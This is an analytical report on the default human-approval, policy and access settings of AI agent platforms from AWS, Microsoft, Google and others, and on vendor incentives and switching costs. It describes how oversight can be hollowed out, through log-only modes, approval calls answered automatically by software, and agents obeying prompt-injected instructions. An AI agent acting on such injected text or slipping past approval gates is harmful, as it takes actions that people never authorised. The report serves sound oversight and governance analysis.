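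None of this protects an agent until somebody creates the engine and attaches it to a gateway. According to AWS's guide to log-only mode, from August 2026, an attached engine enforces its rules by default. But according to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, a technical reference from April, the builder has to specify either enforcement or logging. AWS may have changed the product between the two documents. Under the April version, builders are in the same position as Johnson and Goldstein's third group, because they can't proceed without choosing.

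AWS recommends testing rules in log-only mode before enforcing them, and it counts the requests that a rule would have decided differently. This is sensible because a badly written rule could block all of an agent's legitimate work. But an engine attached in log-only mode blocks nothing, even if every rule in it is marked as active, so a team that never switches to enforcement will only have figures on how often its agent broke the rules.

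The engine also differs from an approval gate in that it can only allow or deny a type of call, not refer it to a person. In AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, one rule lets an agent approve a routine renewal of food benefits if the household's income hasn't changed and the agent's confidence is at least 92%. A second rule forbids approval if the income has changed, so that a caseworker decides. The builder has to add another component to deliver the case to the caseworker and wait, and AWS suggests its workflow service, Step Functions, for this. Builders have to write their own code for escalation that depends on circumstances, such as when an agent is about to refuse benefits to a household with small children.

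### Microsoft's four different defaults

Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building agents in code, lets agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to such tools. A firm such as GitHub runs an MCP server, and an agent that connects to it can use the tools it offers. Every call to such a tool needs approval unless the builder changes the setting, according to Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers*. The builder can switch approval off or list the tools that do or don't need it. But an agent has access to every tool on the server, including any that delete things, unless the builder supplies a shorter list.

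Foundry pauses the call until it is approved or rejected, but the builder's own program has to obtain that decision. In Microsoft's examples, the reply contains the request's ID and the value "true" or "false", but doesn't show who decided. Foundry would accept "true" from a program that always returns it, just as it would from a careful reviewer. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026), a tutorial on building a proper approval gate in Foundry, describes teams that say they require human approval even though the calling software fills in the answer.

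Copying an example can also override the default. Microsoft's samples in Python, C#, TypeScript and Java all keep approval on, but its sample for the REST interface, which lets any program call Foundry over the web, sets approval to "never". That sample is harmless as written because it only reads public documentation. A builder who copies it and swaps in a server that can change records turns approval off without deciding to. Microsoft's *Tools and Your First Code (Part 2)* instead keeps approval on as good practice and shows how to switch it off for trusted servers.

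Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for writing agents, has the opposite default. Chaganti's *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* gives the example of a function that irreversibly cancels a customer's order. The framework runs it automatically unless the builder marks it as requiring approval. Microsoft also tells developers to set approval function by function.

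Copilot Studio is for people who build agents largely without code, whom Microsoft calls makers. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* describes the default settings for a workflow that a maker adds to an agent, such as one that updates a customer's account. The agent decides when to use the workflow, works out the input values from the conversation, and asks the user only for details it can't find. The option to ask the user before running the workflow is set to "No", so if the maker changes nothing, the agent can update the account without the user's approval.

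Microsoft has been adding stronger controls, but makers have to switch them on. In a roadmap entry of 1 September, Microsoft (2026) described a setting for each tool that pauses the agent until a person approves the call, approves such calls for the rest of the session, or refuses. The setting was then still in development and due for release that month. A feature called hooks appeared in preview at the end of September. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, explains that a hook can run a workflow before every tool call and refuse the call regardless of the agent's output. Hooks work only with agents on one of Copilot Studio's underlying systems, and Microsoft charges for them by usage.

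The fourth default is in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to Microsoft's documentation from July 2025, when an agent uses a plugin (a connection to an outside service), Copilot shows the user the data and asks before sending it. Users can normally choose "always allow" for requests that fetch data, but not for requests that create, change or delete it.

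The differences seem to depend on who made the tool, since the platforms tend to ask for a person's approval before running outside tools but not the builder's own. Foundry's MCP servers and Copilot's plugins often belong to other companies, and Microsoft warns that it doesn't test or verify outside MCP servers. The functions in Agent Framework and the workflows in Copilot Studio are usually the builder's own. This is a reasonable way to guard against a malicious supplier, but a tool's origin is a poor guide to the consequences of using it. Under these defaults, an agent needs a person's approval to read a public help file through an MCP server, but can cancel orders through the builder's own function without it.

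### What a new agent can reach

In Copilot Studio, a maker can connect a tool using their own login. Anyone who then chats with the agent uses that tool with the maker's access. If a payroll manager builds a helpdesk agent this way, a junior employee might get answers from files that only the manager can open. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio, an IT company, administrators have been able to block this since 25 August 2026, but the block is off by default.

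Microsoft's alternative is to give agents their own identities. Entra Agent ID extends Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins and access, to agents. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed reference model for governing AI in large organisations, lists it alongside Microsoft's controls over agents' access and lifecycle. Some Copilot Studio agents can also have a Microsoft 365 account with limited permissions (Microsoft, *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*). A separate identity makes it easier to cut off one agent, but it doesn't make the agent get approval before acting, so an agent with permission to send payments can still send a wrong one.

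### Google's gateway

Of the three companies, Google sets the most restrictive access defaults, through its Agent Gateway, a checkpoint for traffic between agents, users and tools. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, agents can reach only resources that an administrator has explicitly authorised, and the gateway blocks tools missing from the organisation's registry. A service that checks the agent's identity and permissions is on by default for outgoing traffic. Model Armor, which looks for leaks of sensitive data and for hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, is optional.

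The overview also says that Agent Runtime, Google's agent hosting service, routes traffic through the gateway automatically, but this seems to describe what happens after the builder has set up the connection. In the setup instructions, Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway*, the builder creates a gateway, specifies it when deploying the agent, then registers the agent and grants it access. Google also supplies a command for checking that the agent connected.

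Before then, the default-deny rules don't apply. Aviatrix says agents on Google's platform have unrestricted outbound internet access by default. Aviatrix sells a firewall that restricts that access, so its claim should be treated with caution, but Google's own instructions are consistent with it.

If a builder completes the setup without asking for a dedicated agent identity, the agent runs under a default account that Google provides. The agent then does not appear in the menu where administrators write certain rules about agents' behaviour, and Google gives no warning. However, administrators can stop builders from skipping the gateway by requiring every new agent to use an approved one.

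Google also recommends a trial period. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* advises starting in dry-run mode, which records violations without blocking them, and switching to enforcement once the rules work. Google's practical exercise *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* follows the same order. As with AWS, an organisation can adopt the product and leave enforcement off indefinitely.

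Like AgentCore's policy engine, the gateway controls access, and it has no built-in step for asking a person. Suppose the housing organisation authorises its repair agent to use the booking system. The gateway will stop the agent from contacting the payroll system, but it will let through a booking for the wrong flat.

### Protocols, frameworks and coding agents

MCP itself leaves approval to whoever builds the application. In the November 2025 edition of the specification, the chapter on tools says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. The introduction is stronger, saying that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the specification gives such words their formal meaning only in capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. So human approval is formally a recommendation, which a developer may depart from for a good reason.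 The specification also acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce its own safety principles.

Agent frameworks make human approval easy to add. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, describes it as a one-line flag that every agent framework now includes, and regards the approval screen and the rules behind it as the harder part. According to AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a conference talk, builders using LangGraph, a widely used framework, can insert an interruption at any step. A reviewer can then approve the step, reject it or correct the information the agent is using. If the builder adds no interruption, the agent continues without pausing.

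Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides tools much as Microsoft does. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in tools in Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, run without confirmation, while MCP tools wait for approval. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, is stricter. It says that newly added tools require the user's confirmation until somebody ticks a box to turn this off.

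Anthropic and AWS chose opposite defaults for their coding agents. According to its 2025 documentation, Anthropic's Claude Code started with read-only permission and asked before editing files or running commands that could change something. Users could choose a mode that accepted edits automatically, or skip the prompts entirely with an option whose name includes the word "dangerously". AWS's Kiro launched in 2025 with autopilot mode as the default. In that mode, the agent creates and changes files without waiting for approval at each step, and the developer can review or undo the changes later. In supervised mode, the developer accepts or rejects the edits after each turn.

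There is a reasonable case for Kiro's default. Developers can normally undo file edits, so these belong in the autonomous tier of AWS's reliability practice. Commands are riskier because a single one can delete a database.

### Logs and stopping

None of the three platforms gives the builder a full approval record by default. Google's gateway records every interaction that passes through it, but its default-deny rule also applies to the agent's connections to Google's logging services, so the agent's own logs may not arrive until the builder authorises those connections. On AWS, detailed records of policy decisions require tracing on the gateway, and Step Functions sends its history to the log service only if the builder has enabled logging. The builder's approval application has to supply the reviewer's name. Foundry leaves the audit record to the customer, and Bertram's Foundry tutorial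 has a section on building it.

Most of these controls stop an action but leave the agent running. In AgentCore, a rule forbidding every tool call would take effect within seconds if the engine is enforcing, but only for calls that pass through the gateway. In Anthropic's hosted service, a running session keeps the approval settings it started with, so an administrator who tightens them after noticing a problem will restrict only later sessions.

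AgentCore's hosting service ends sessions by default in one case, when a program fails to answer health checks for 15 minutes. The rule is meant to stop frozen programs, but a badly written approval gate can also trigger it. If the program does nothing else while it waits for a reviewer, it can't answer the health checks, and AWS ends the session with the request still pending.

### The defaults compared

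The date is that of the documentation or the test behind each row.

| Product | With no settings changed | What the customer has to add | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Functions run without asking | Confirmation for each action, or return of control | August 2026 |
| AgentCore Policy | No checks until an engine is attached; then denies whatever no rule permits | A gateway, an engine and rules | August 2026 |
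| Microsoft Foundry, MCP tools | Every call needs approval; all the server's tools are available | An approval screen, an audit record and a list of permitted tools | April 2026 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Functions run without asking | An approval flag on each function | Undated |
| Copilot Studio workflows | Run without asking the user | The "ask" setting, or hooks (preview, charged by usage) | June 2026; hooks, October 2026 |
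| Microsoft 365 Copilot plugins | Asks before sending data | Nothing | July 2025 |
| Google Agent Gateway | No checks until an agent is connected; then blocks whatever is unauthorised | A gateway, registration and access rules | September 2026 |
| Claude Managed Agents | Built-in tools run; MCP tools ask | A policy for the built-in tools | Undated |
| Glean | New tools ask the user | Nothing | Undated |
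| Claude Code | Asks before edits and commands | Nothing | 2025 |
| Kiro | Edits files without step-by-step approval | Supervised mode | 2025 |

Improving a default may do little for agents that already exist. Glean, for instance, doesn't overwrite the settings of existing agents when an administrator changes the default.

### Where the defaults fall short of the advice

AWS has the widest gap between its advice and its defaults. It recommends user confirmation as a defence against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It says that without confirmation, a Bedrock agent that comes across an instruction to take an unintended action will carry it out. In the re:Invent talk, an AWS architect advised teams new to agents to begin with as much human involvement as possible and reduce it as they came to trust the agent. But Bedrock agents act without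 user confirmation unless the builder turns it on for each action.

Copilot Studio sets "Ask the end user before running" to "No" by default, but the Microsoft page that gives this default also recommends the option for sensitive or regulated fields and for any change made on the user's behalf. Making such changes is one of the main reasons to give an agent a workflow. The default login settings also fall short of Microsoft's governance guidance, which says an agent that fetches data for a user should have only that user's permissions. Microsoft has called "Secure by Default" one of its core security principles and said that Copilot Studio is committed to it.

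Foundry's default for approvals is stricter than Microsoft's advice. Microsoft recommends approval for high-risk operations, especially those that write data, but Foundry by default requires it for every MCP call, including harmless reads. This would be a mistake under AWS's security practice. Foundry's default for access is looser than Microsoft's advice, because it permits all tools, while Microsoft advises listing the permitted ones.

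Google's defaults match its advice on access once the gateway is running. The builder has to create the human supervision that Google Cloud recommends in its reference architecture for connecting business systems, because no default provides it. The advice on access may also be hard to follow in full. In the same reference architecture, Google recommends the gateway for a design whose main agent runs on Cloud Run, a general hosting service, but the gateway overview of August 2026 doesn't list Cloud Run among the supported places to run an agent.

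Cloud providers have a fair excuse for some of these defaults, because they can't know what a customer's functions do. A function called "update" might change a shopping basket or a pension, and users who had to approve every call would soon click without reading. But Microsoft 365 Copilot already treats requests that fetch data differently from requests that change it, which doesn't require knowledge of the customer's business. Other platforms could pause by default before running any function that the builder hasn't marked as read-only. Or they could refuse to save a new function until the builder has chosen whether it needs approval, just as AWS's April reference requires a choice of mode for the policy engine.

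## The case for letting cloud providers lead

Cloud providers have a serious argument for leading on the oversight of agents, even though their defaults often fall short of their own advice. They see systems fail across many customers, can correct their guidance in weeks, and can build a rule into a product so that it works even if nobody reads the guidance. The companies mostly make this argument about cloud security in general, but it applies fairly well to agents because permissions, logs and approval gates are parts of the same systems.

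### Experience and speed

The oldest version of the argument is that expertise is scarce. Google's *Security in the cloud* claims there wouldn't be enough security professionals in the world if every business had to protect itself alone. Its example is the processor flaws that became public in January 2018. Google updated its own infrastructure, and most of its customers could carry on working. A housing organisation that wants an agent to book repairs is in a similar position to those customers, since it probably employs nobody who has seen many agents go wrong.

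Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's security chief, argues in Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2023) that the cloud is more secure than most companies' own data centres, provided the customer's configuration is suitably protected. That is a big condition, because customers often make configuration mistakes. Google's response is what it calls "shared fate", in which the cloud provider also helps with the customer's side of the work. Venables told SiliconANGLE (2023) that this means better defaults, guidance, guardrails and ready-made configuration code.

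Microsoft's guidance draws on its own use of agents, and few regulators run enough agents to learn the same way. *The agentic future* describes what Microsoft's IT department, which calls itself "Customer Zero", has learned over three years. The department's approval processes for ordinary internal software didn't scale well to agents, so it now recommends reviews based on risk. An employee who builds a simple agent that can only read documents needs no review. Professional developers building agents that can change data go through reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI. Microsoft says many of these lessons went into Agent 365, its product for managing agents.

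Public rules tend to change more slowly than cloud providers' guidance. In its *Agentic AI Lens*, AWS promises to update its advice as "new patterns emerge from production deployments", while the European standards for the AI Act have been late. Some public rules also leave agents out. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites the guidance on model risk that three US banking regulators issued in April 2026. A footnote in that guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, although the regulators still hold each bank responsible for governing such systems. AWS had extended its finance lens to agents in January 2026, so a bank's builders could get specific advice on agents from AWS but not from their regulators' new guidance.

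### From a requirement to working code

Joshi and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and MIT, also independently support the claim that public frameworks leave the means of enforcement open. "Standards say what to control, not how to enforce it," they write. One of their examples is AIUC-1, a published certification standard for agents, whose control B006 is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is even broader. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and doesn't specify how software should enforce any of it.

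AWS's AgentCore has a mechanism for almost exactly what B006 requires. Suppose the housing organisation wants its agent to book repairs costing up to £200 and do nothing else:

1. The builder connects the booking system to an AgentCore gateway and makes the gateway the agent's only route to it.
2. The builder writes a rule permitting bookings up to £200 and attaches a policy engine that enforces it.
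3. The agent requests a £150 booking. The rule permits it, so the request goes through.
4. The agent requests a £900 booking. No rule permits it, so the engine refuses, however good the agent's reasons sound.

The builder now has something an auditor can test by having the agent request a booking for £201. With B006 alone, the builder would have had to design all of this.

Somebody at the housing organisation still has to decide which actions count as unauthorised, though, including whether £200 is the right limit. Joshi and colleagues also argue that Cedar, the language of AgentCore's rules, covers only part of what governance requires. It can permit or forbid an action, but it has no built-in way to attach a duty to one, such as telling the head of security whenever an agent installs software. They have a reason to stress this gap, because they have developed a rival system that fills it.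 But AgentCore's policy engine can't refer a call to a person either, which suggests they are right about the limits of such rules. When a cloud provider turns a requirement into code, builders may come to treat the part the product can express as the whole requirement.

Public frameworks are also vague partly by choice. Australia's voluntary AI guardrails include human oversight but are deliberately based on principles, so organisations can fit them to their own risks. Williams, Mediratta and Chen, who work for PwC and AWS, say in *Architecting agentic AI for scale and trust from the start* that organisations must therefore demonstrate that their governance is good enough, and they offer AWS's tools and PwC's advice for doing so. Public bodies can be more specific when they want to be. According to Joshi and colleagues, US security agencies and their foreign allies have jointly recommended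 checking an agent's permissions at every call, not just when the agent starts.

### The precedent of public storage

The best-known case of a cloud provider using a default to fix a widespread mistake is Amazon's storage service, S3. Some customers accidentally made their buckets, the containers that hold their files, public. Anyone who found or guessed a bucket's name could then read its contents, which in some cases included medical records or voter registrations. AWS tried making the mistake more visible, for instance by listing public buckets first, but TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concludes that none of this seemed to work.

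In late 2018 AWS released Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any others that would make a bucket public. At first AWS turned it on by default only for buckets created in its web console, not for those created by customers' scripts and other software. In *Advanced Notice* (2022), published on 13 December, AWS said it would extend the default to all new buckets. The change began on 5 April 2023 and had reached every AWS region by 28 April, according to AWS (2023). It didn't affect existing buckets, and AWS still warns in *ACCT.08* that customers can expose those by mistake.

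There is good evidence that the earlier, partial default wasn't enough. In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) collected the names of 2.1 million buckets on AWS, Google Cloud and Alibaba, partly by training software to guess them. Among AWS's public buckets, the share that strangers could alter fell in 2017 and 2018, then rose again and was higher in 2020, despite the new controls. The researchers thought the likely cause was AWS's complicated permissions, which numbered more than 100, compared with Google's 14. Google partly funded the study. Customers were also slow to notice trouble. Strangers had left files in thousands of public buckets, often to warn the owners, and 46% of the owners kept uploading afterwards.

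The evidence that exposures fell after April 2023 is weaker and comes mainly from Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and analyses its own customers' settings. The figures below are from its *State of AWS Security* (2022) and *State of Cloud Security* (2024).

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS buckets open to the public | 2% | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| AWS buckets covered by Block Public Access | Not given | 73% | 79% |
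| Microsoft Azure storage containers open to the public | Not given | 5% | 2.6% |

The share fell from 2% to 1.5% over the period when AWS changed its default, but the 2022 sample was smaller and Datadog may have counted public buckets differently that year. The share hardly moved over the next year, when the new default was in force throughout. That isn't very surprising, since the default didn't change existing buckets and some buckets are public on purpose, such as those that host websites. In 2025 Datadog found that adoption of the blocks was levelling off, and Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, noted that leaks from public storage were still happening.

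Azure's figures look better. Microsoft began blocking public access by default on storage accounts created after November 2023, and the share of containers that were public roughly halved within a year. The default probably helped, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation. Keeping new containers private could have caused that drop on its own only if the number of containers in Datadog's sample had nearly doubled that year. Otherwise, customers must also have closed or deleted old public containers, or the sample must have changed.

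A different AWS setting provides a cleaner comparison. In 2019 AWS introduced a safer way for its virtual servers to obtain their login credentials, but left customers to enforce its use. Three years later, 93% of servers in Datadog's sample still didn't do so. AWS then made enforcement the default in a popular version of its operating system. By September 2024, 42% of the servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced the safer method, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Customers had also become more aware of the problem, so the default wasn't the only cause, but the large gap between new and old servers is consistent with the default having mattered.

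The storage case supports changing defaults much more than it supports publishing guidance. In *Heads-Up*, AWS acknowledges that it had long recommended both of the storage settings it was about to turn on by default, one of which removes an older system of permissions. After years of that advice, enough buckets were still exposed for AWS to think the change worthwhile.

The case also counts against the claim about speed. AWS needed only 23 days to apply the new default worldwide, but it did so more than four years after releasing the setting. Cloud providers also don't always act on failures they can see. Cable and colleagues set up 35 deliberately exposed buckets on each of the three clouds, and strangers found some within 24 hours. AWS took four months to send a warning, and the other two companies sent none.

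A default can also spread a bad practice. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), AI resources in Microsoft's Foundry come with long-lived access keys, which an attacker can keep using after stealing them. Datadog advises against such keys, but 97% of organisations on Azure leave the default in place.

Default approval gates may not stay on as reliably as default privacy settings for storage did. Most customers lose nothing when their buckets are private, but an approval gate takes up someone's time at every action it covers, so builders have an ongoing reason to switch it off.

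### Experience without published evidence

The main objection to relying on the companies' experience is that it isn't evidence of safety. AWS hasn't published data on the teams whose "collective experience" its lens is meant to represent, so readers can't tell how many agents those teams ran, how many incidents they had, or whether agents with approval gates caused less harm than agents without them. The teams also aren't a random sample, since a company that abandoned its agent after a disaster may not have contributed. If a team used tiered oversight and had no incidents, the reason could be the oversight, a harmless agent, or luck.

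Experience with older systems may carry over only partly to agents. In January 2026 NIST asked for advice on securing agents, and AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes the company's reply as "grounded in our experience". Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarised the replies for NIST. They report wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security practices are still relevant but will need adapting. Respondents also saw several roles for government, including help with implementation, which cloud providers say is one of the things they do best.

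Defenders of the guidance reasonably point out that engineers in many fields rely on expert judgment because trials are slow or impractical, and that customers don't want their failures made public. Public frameworks seldom come with trial results either, and a team building an agent now has to choose a design. These are good reasons to take AWS's advice seriously, but they don't show that a design that follows it is safe. Confidentiality is also a weaker reason for withholding results than the others, because Datadog publishes combined figures from thousands of customers without naming them. Microsoft's account of its own agents is more informative than AWS's claim, since readers can see which process failed and what replaced it, but it covers only one company, which sells the resulting product.

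The lack of data matters more for approval gates than it did for storage. Cable and colleagues could search for exposed buckets from outside, which is how they found that AWS's 2018 controls hadn't solved the problem. Nobody can search the internet for missing approval gates or for reviewers who approve everything. Those records are in customers' accounts, and the cloud providers are among the few organisations that could collect them at scale, with the customers' permission.

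### Fast revision in both directions

If a company can tighten its guidance in weeks, it can loosen it just as quickly. AWS could move a type of action from the approve tier to the notify tier, and a builder who had already read the page might never find out. Readers already have trouble telling what has changed. For example, AWS gives two differing accounts of the AgentCore policy engine's default.

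Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduce an agent as a cautious pilot and then reduce its confirmation requirements step by step. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system but is still governed as a pilot, although nobody decided to allow this. A cloud provider that gradually relaxed its guidance in the same way could affect many firms at once.

AWS gave customers almost four months' notice of the storage change, which is the best reply to this worry. But it had a practical reason to warn them, because a stricter default can break their software. AWS would have less reason to announce a looser recommendation, since that breaks nothing and few customers would complain that they hadn't been told. A dated list of changes would make such a revision much easier to spot. AWS keeps one for its Generative AI Lens and could do the same for the Agentic AI Lens.

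## The case that the guidance serves the companies that write it

The companies that advise builders on human oversight also sell tools for it, rent out the computers that agents run on, and write the contracts that cover those agents. Their guidance could therefore help them sell products, discourage customers from switching providers, place responsibility for an agent's mistakes on the customer, and protect income from usage-based charges for agents. The evidence is strongest for the effect on switching and weakest for the effect on income from usage-based charges.

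### Products inside the practices

AWS names 11 of its own products and none from a competitor in its two main practices on approval, counting the parts of AgentCore separately. In the reliability practice, which sorts actions into autonomous, notify and approve tiers, it names four: AgentCore Policy, Bedrock Guardrails, the monitoring service CloudWatch and the coding agent Kiro. In the security practice, it names eight, including CloudWatch again, Step Functions for pausing a workflow and the storage service S3 for the reviewer's evidence.

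The count alone proves little, because AWS writes the lens for its own customers, who need to know which service does what. A better test is whether the named products do what AWS recommends them for.

In the reliability practice, AWS tells builders to encode all three tiers as rules in AgentCore Policy. But AgentCore Policy only allows or denies calls, so it can't carry out the notify and approve tiers by itself. AWS also tells builders to pause the agent and route the request to a person, but it doesn't name a service for this, so builders have to look in the security practice to find one, Step Functions.

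Kiro is a worse fit. AWS says Kiro's supervised and autopilot modes "mirror the tiered oversight model", but tiered oversight sorts actions by risk, and each Kiro mode treats harmless and dangerous edits alike. That is close to the uniform oversight AWS warns against in the same practice. Builders learn nothing about approval gates from the comparison, and it's hard to see who benefits from it apart from AWS.

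Microsoft mentions Agent 365, its product for managing agents, ten times in its governance article. It advises, "If Agent 365 is available, use the built-in registry." It recommends Entra Agent ID, another Microsoft product, for organisations that don't have Agent 365 at scale. But it accepts that a small organisation may be able to track its first agents by hand, perhaps in a spreadsheet.

Google is the exception. Google Cloud describes its human-in-the-loop pattern without naming a single Google product.

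### What the recommended products cost

Microsoft charges $15 per user per month for Agent 365, or $99 for Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle that includes it. Large organisations that buy it separately must already have either the E5 version of Microsoft 365 or two of Microsoft's security suites. However, the registry that Microsoft recommends is free with any Microsoft cloud subscription. So are agent identities, basic usage figures and the ability to block or delete an agent.

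Other parts of the advice cost money to follow. Microsoft recommends keeping a single inventory of agents, but the feature that imports agents from other companies' platforms into it requires a paid licence. So do the map of agents and the controls over which tools agents may use, both recommended in the governance article. If 200 of the housing organisation's employees used agents with these features, the licences would cost $36,000 a year.

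Microsoft says that customers who already pay for the Copilot assistant still need Agent 365 for full protection, because Agent 365 "is about controlling what AI is allowed to do". These customers may also struggle to work out how many licences to buy. Microsoft warns that an organisation may be breaking the licence terms if unlicensed users benefit from the paid features, but acknowledges in the same answer that customers can't easily see which users interact with which agents. It recommends licensing broadly, which avoids the problem and brings Microsoft more money.

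Bundling also encourages customers to choose Microsoft's own product. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, the E7 bundle costs $15 a month less per user than E5 and the other three components would cost separately. Agent 365 costs the same amount, so a customer who wanted everything else in the bundle would get it for nothing and have little reason to look at a competitor's product.

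AWS earns very little directly from oversight. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* listed a policy check at $0.000025 in December 2026. One of AWS's pricing examples is a customer support agent that handles a million requests a month and makes ten tool calls for each. Its computing time and memory cost $6,703 a month, before any charge for the model. At the listed prices, policy checks on all ten million calls would add $250, and passing the calls through the gateway would add $50.

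AWS therefore has much more to gain from hosting the agent than from supervising it. Customers could in principle buy AgentCore's policy checks separately and host the agent elsewhere. But AgentCore Policy checks only calls that go through AgentCore's gateway, so these customers would still depend on AWS for every tool call.

### How oversight ties an agent to one platform

Suppose the housing organisation follows AWS's advice carefully and decides a year later to move its repair agent to Microsoft. It could probably reuse most of the agent's written instructions. The oversight would be harder to move:

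- **Identity:** The agent's permissions belong to its identity on AWS. Somebody would have to create a new one in Microsoft's Entra system and grant it access to the booking system again.
- **Policies:** The rule that limits bookings to £200 works on calls through AgentCore's gateway. The team would have to recreate the limit on the new platform and test it.
- **Approvals:** The approval application sends each reviewer's answer to AWS's workflow service. A developer would have to connect it to Microsoft's platform instead.
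- **Logs:** A year of approval decisions would stay in AWS's systems unless the organisation exported them. Without them, managers couldn't tell whether reviewers had become more or less careful after the move.

Following the guidance can make it more expensive to leave a cloud provider, even if every piece of advice is sound, because a customer with rules and an approval gate has much more to rebuild than a careless customer with neither. The provider can benefit from this without intending it.

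*The Enterprise AI Governance Layer as a Control Plane* (Sure, 2026), which proposes the AGL-1 reference model, notes that AWS, Microsoft, Google and IBM are all building such controls into their platforms. The paper, by an independent researcher, calls the results "vendor-specific and fragmented" and argues that large organisations need a governance model that works across all of them. It doesn't measure switching costs, but its description fits the repair agent's case.

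The companies have also made leaving easier in some ways. AgentCore can send monitoring data to outside tools, including Datadog's, through the open standard OpenTelemetry, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Now Generally Available for Building and Scaling AI Agents* (2025). It also connects to tools that a customer already offers through MCP, another open standard. AWS says its identity service works with other companies' login systems, including Microsoft's.

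Microsoft tells organisations to standardise on open protocols, and its Agent Framework is open source, as Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted. A customer that switches providers can therefore keep an agent's code and tool connections. But the open protocols and framework don't carry over the permissions, approval rules or records of past decisions, which make up most of human oversight.

### The UK cloud inquiry

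The best evidence that switching is difficult comes from the *Cloud services market investigation* by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), although it studied cloud computing in general, not agents. Ofcom, the communications regulator, referred the market to the CMA in October 2023, and the CMA published its final decision on 31 July 2025.

National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market* reports that the inquiry found AWS and Microsoft together took up to 70% of UK customers' cloud spending, and that customers faced technical and commercial barriers to switching providers. The inquiry also found that Microsoft's software licensing made it harder for AWS and Google to compete. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let it set rules on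 matters such as pricing and interoperability. Both companies objected, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*.

The CMA has not followed that recommendation so far. On 31 March 2026 it accepted commitments from the two companies on interoperability and on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. The commitments are non-binding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. Microsoft says it has abolished egress fees for customers who move their data elsewhere. By October, the CMA acknowledged the lower fees but wanted both companies to go further, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026).

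Lower egress fees would do little for the housing organisation, because its rules and permissions contain very little data and most of the expense is in rebuilding and testing them. The CMA's next step was more relevant to agents. On 19 November it asked for evidence on how cloud developers use identity and access management, the systems that control who can use what (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). The questionnaire also covers how easily developers can switch (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

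AWS has also added identity features that make access policies easier to set up, according to Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers*. These features help customers moving to AWS, but they would help customers leaving it only if they also made the policies easier to recreate elsewhere.

The CMA opened a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* discusses the embedding of AI assistants and "emerging agentic technologies" in that software. The regulator is also examining whether bundling, limited interoperability and default settings make switching harder, according to *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*. Such an inquiry might look at bundling like the inclusion of Agent 365 in E7. The CMA provisionally decided on 16 October to designate Microsoft, and its *Proposed decision*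 (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

### Who answers for an agent's actions

Cloud providers usually describe security as a shared responsibility, in which they protect the infrastructure and the customer answers for what it builds there. They describe agents in much the same way. In a post on financial services, AWS says agents act "on behalf of your organization". AWS also offers a service that lets a shop's agent complete sales, but says that it neither processes the payments nor holds the money, and that the shop remains the "merchant of record", the business responsible for the sale.

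Microsoft tells organisations to "assign clear ownership for AI outcomes". It sells Agent 365 under the general licence terms for all its online services, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365*. On its page of licensing answers, Microsoft disclaims any warranties about the content and states that the customer's agreement prevails over the page if they conflict. Customers should presumably treat other advice on a web page with similar caution, since it isn't a promise that the recommended design will work.

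A cynical reading is that approval gates help cloud providers because they leave the last decision to a customer's employee. Suppose the repair agent proposes a fraudulent £900 payment, and a housing officer approves it after a long afternoon of requests. If the builder followed AWS's advice, the log contains the officer's name, the decision and the time. An investigator will probably start with the officer, even if the review screen left out the warning signs.

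But the housing organisation, rather than AWS, would probably have had to answer for a payment even without the gate, because the organisation configured the agent and gave it access to the money. The gate mainly shifts blame within the organisation, from the people who built the agent to the person who clicked "approve".

The records also help the customer, who can use them to show a regulator that somebody considered a payment or to protect an officer who refused one. AWS advises giving reviewers the full context, which would be unnecessary if it only wanted somebody to blame.

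The harder case is a fault in the platform itself, such as a policy engine letting a forbidden payment through. The advice on approval gates doesn't settle who would pay for the loss. That would depend on the customer's contract and the applicable law, and a large bank may be able to negotiate better terms than a housing organisation.

### Agents that customers pay for by use

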